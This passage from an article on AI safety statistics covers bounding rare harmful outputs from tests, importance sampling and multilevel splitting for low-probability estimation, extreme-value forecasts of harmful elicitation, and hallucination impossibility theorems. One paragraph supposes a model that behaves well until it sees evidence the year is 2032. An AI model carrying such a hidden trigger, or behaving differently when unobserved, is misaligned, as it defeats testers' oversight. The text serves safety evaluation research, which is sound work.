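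| Beaver with InferenceGuard | 99.7% | 10.26 | 39 |
| Beaver with InferenceGuard and critic | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

These are large improvements, but the method was designed to be almost surely safe, and nearly 9 per cent of Alpaca's responses still went over the budget. Safety alone would have been easier to achieve. A rival method that used the cost model to pick one token at a time kept 98.4 per cent of Beaver's responses within the budget, but its average reward was only 0.01.

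The safety cost comes from a learned model, which both guided the search and scored the results. Suppose 20 per cent of an AI model's candidate responses are harmful, and the cost model misses one harmful response in a hundred but never rejects a harmless one. Out of 1,000 candidates, 800 harmless and 2 harmful ones pass. The reported safety rate would be 100 per cent, but about one in 400 of the responses that pass would be harmful. Searching for the best-scoring candidates can make this worse, because it may favour texts that the cost model misjudges.

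The theory also assumes that safety costs are never negative, but the average cost for Beaver with the critic was −2.94. This mismatch probably matters more for helpfulness than for safety, because a response that stays within the budget at every step also ends within it. Ji and colleagues leave *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, to future work.

### A billion queries and ten thousand tests

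If each query has a probability of 10⁻⁹ of producing a harmful output, the probability of at least one harmful output in a billion independent queries is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63.

If each query independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a harmful output, the probability of at least one harmful output in ten billion queries is about 0.99995. If the queries never stopped, a harmful output would almost surely occur eventually, by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma. Jones and colleagues write that deployed models process billions of queries a day, so a one-in-a-billion failure could happen daily. To reduce the chance of any failure in a billion queries to 1 per cent, the probability per query would have to be about 10⁻¹¹.

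Real queries are not independent, especially when they come from attackers. Someone who finds a prompt that produces harmful output can reuse it and share it with others, so the average over past queries may greatly underestimate future risk.

Now suppose testers run n independent tests and see no failures. If the failure probability is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

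p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 10,000 clean tests, the 95 per cent upper limit is therefore about 3 in 10,000. If the true probability were higher than that, the testers would have seen at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. It doesn't follow that the true probability has a 95 per cent chance of being below the limit, which would depend on what we believed before the tests.

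A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 failures in a billion queries. To bring the upper limit down to one in a billion, the testers would need about three billion tests without a failure. Even if Beaver's perfect score covers all 3,400 prompts in the test set, the upper limit on the probability of going over the budget is still about 9 in 10,000.

No number of clean tests can bring the upper limit on the probability of harm to zero. Ten thousand clean tests barely distinguish a probability of exactly zero from one in a billion, since the likelihood ratio between the two is only 1.00001. Anyone who concludes that the probability is exactly zero needs another reason, such as a mask or a proof. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the queries the model will receive.

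### Estimating what sampling can't reach

Researchers can try to estimate a small probability from the way a model works instead of running billions of tests. In early experiments, Wu and Hilton used three transformers with one, two and four layers, small enough to run about 4.3 billion times for each kind of input, which gave them nearly correct answers to compare their estimates with. The rare event was that a particular token had the highest logit after a random input, and they chose tokens for which this had a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have found no cases, and a count of zero can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

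One solution is *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a distribution where the event is more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the event happens only if three positions each contain a certain token, and each does so with probability 1/1,000. The event then has probability 10⁻⁹. If we instead put each token in its place with probability 1/2, the event happens in one sample out of eight. We count each such sample not as 1 but as

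(1/1,000 ÷ 1/2)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹,

the ratio of its original probability to its new one. The average is 1/8 × 8 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁹, as it should be.

With a real model, nobody knows in advance which tokens matter. Wu and Hilton found promising ones by calculating how replacing each input token would change the target's logit. One version adjusted each position separately and worked better on the smaller models. Another changed inputs one token at a time, taking the rest of the text into account, and worked better on the larger models.

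Another method needs no example of the event. It records the model's final internal state for a sample of inputs and splits each state into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real states into about four billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target token. Sorting makes the count fast. But the method treats the two parts as independent, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

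Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and recombining the states gave the second best. Fitting a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest one was hardly better than guessing the same number for every token. The experiments covered only single output tokens and inputs whose tokens were independent, so they are far from estimating the risk of a harmful plan.

Importance sampling fails if the search never finds an input that triggers the event. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it receives convincing evidence that the year is 2032. Testers might be unable to forge such evidence, but they could define a distribution of documents in which the details they don't know, such as the president's name, are random. A few of those documents would be convincing. A method that examined the model's internal workings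 might then estimate the probability of bad behaviour without producing a convincing document.

Hilton's group has since moved to theory, studying simpler networks with random weights. Its "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, for any quantity we can estimate by random sampling, some algorithm that uses the model's structure can estimate it at least as well. No such algorithm yet exists for large language models, where the conjecture would matter most for safety.

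Some estimators also return exactly zero for events that do happen. Wu and Hilton measured the error of an estimate q, when the true probability is p, by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of about 6.7, one ten times too high receives about 1.4, and an estimate of zero receives an infinite penalty. Each method's estimates were adjusted to avoid infinite penalties, using a formula fitted to the known answers. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those answers in practice. Their measure gives an estimate of zero a large but finite penalty, and the user can choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

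They also propose a new estimator based on *multilevel splitting*, which reaches a rare event in stages. The software starts with many internal states and scores each by how close it is to producing the target token. It might keep the top tenth and set a threshold at the lowest score among them. It then copies those states, changes the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the threshold, and raises the threshold for the next round. If reaching the target takes nine rounds and a tenth of the states survive each time, the estimate is (1/10)⁹, or one in a billion. The random changes follow a distribution fitted to the model's states, so the estimate can be wrong if the fit is poor.

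When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, this method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. Recombination could do better when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model might reasonably prefer a method that errs on the high side.

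### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues took a different approach with larger models, measuring each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if a test of a thousand queries produces no failures, the highest of these probabilities indicate how likely the worst query in a much larger set might be to elicit the behaviour.

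Their method relies on *extreme value theory*, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. If p(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, they assume that for large n

−log p(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are positive constants. They estimate the constants from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose one query in 100 exceeds 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 exceeds 10⁻⁴. Each tenfold increase in n then halves the exponent, so one query in 10,000 should exceed 10⁻² and one in 100,000 should exceed 10⁻¹. A test in which hardly any query had even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of failure would therefore predict that a larger deployment would include queries that fail one time in ten.

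In the main experiments, the researchers generated requests for instructions on making dangerous substances and measured the probability of one particular harmful reply to each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average (measured on a logarithmic scale), compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method.

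The probability of one reply doesn't include the probability of other replies that give the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests and counted those that contained a key word. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and in 75 per cent of cases they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. However, a key word is only a rough sign that a reply is useful.

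A deployment can be risky even if no single query is. A million queries, each with a 10⁻⁵ probability of failure, would produce ten failures on average. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 test queries, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, far less than the step from a thousand queries to billions. They depend on only ten measurements and assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which would not hold if attackers adapted to the model. The formula also assumes that the risk never levels off, with p(n) approaching 1 as n grows, so it can't predict that a behaviour will never occur. If a mask had made the behaviour impossible, every elicitation probability would be zero and there would be no logarithms to fit.

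### Are hallucinations inevitable?

A *hallucination* is a false or unfounded statement by a language model. Two groups published proofs in 2024 that hallucinations are inevitable. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger version of one of these results, then argue that it has little practical importance.

In the impossibility theorem, a language model is any computer program that turns each input text into one output text. Each input has a set of acceptable answers, and the model hallucinates if its answer is not in that set. The theorem states that for some choice of acceptable answers, every such model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs.

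The proof uses a *diagonal argument*. Programs are finite texts, so we can list all the models as h₁, h₂, h₃, … and all the inputs as s₁, s₂, s₃, …. For the input s₅, for example, we define the only acceptable answer as the first text in the list that differs from the answers of the first five models. If we do the same for every input, h₅ is wrong on s₅ and every later input. Every other model is also wrong from its own place in the list onwards, however its developers trained it.

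The theorem proves that there is a standard of correctness that every model fails to meet, but not that ordinary factual questions form such a standard. The construction also allows only one answer to each input. If "I don't know" were always acceptable, a program that always gave that answer would never hallucinate. If prompts are limited in length, there are finitely many of them, so some program stores an acceptable answer to each, and all the failures that the theorem requires can occur on longer prompts.

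Suzuki and colleagues prove in their second theorem that, for any choice of acceptable answers and any probability distribution over inputs, enough training examples can make the probability of a hallucination as small as we like. There remains a small chance of drawing an unlucky set of examples for which this fails. The theorem requires every training answer to be acceptable and the training inputs to come from the same distribution as later ones.

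Both theorems can be true because an infinite set of inputs can have a very small probability. For example, if each positive integer i has probability 1/2ⁱ, the infinitely many integers greater than 20 have a total probability of only about one in a million. By countable additivity, the probabilities of all possible inputs add up to 1, so some finite set of inputs has a total probability of at least 99.9 per cent. A model that answers every input in that set correctly hallucinates on average at most once in a thousand inputs, even if it is wrong about everything else.

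The model in the proof memorises its training examples and returns an empty text for any input it hasn't seen. If inputs are written with a 27-character alphabet and 99.6 per cent of them are at most 20 characters long, the proof's formula requires about 2 × 10³⁴ examples to guarantee a hallucination rate below 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, without assumptions about language, the number of examples any training method needs grows exponentially with input length in the worst case. They don't suggest that real models need this much data, since real language has patterns that a model can learn.

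One reply to the impossibility proofs is that when hallucinations cause practical problems, the fault lies with the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument. This reply seems right, but it doesn't show that anyone can obtain the necessary data or find an algorithm that needs much less, so hallucinations could still be unavoidable in practice.

Whether a small probability is negligible depends on how people use the model. Suzuki and colleagues compare hallucinations to errors in data compression, where engineers accept a tiny chance of losing a message. But a model that hallucinates on one in a million queries would still give about a thousand false answers in a billion queries. The rate also holds only for the distribution of inputs in the theorem, and someone who asks mostly about obscure subjects could get false answers far more often.
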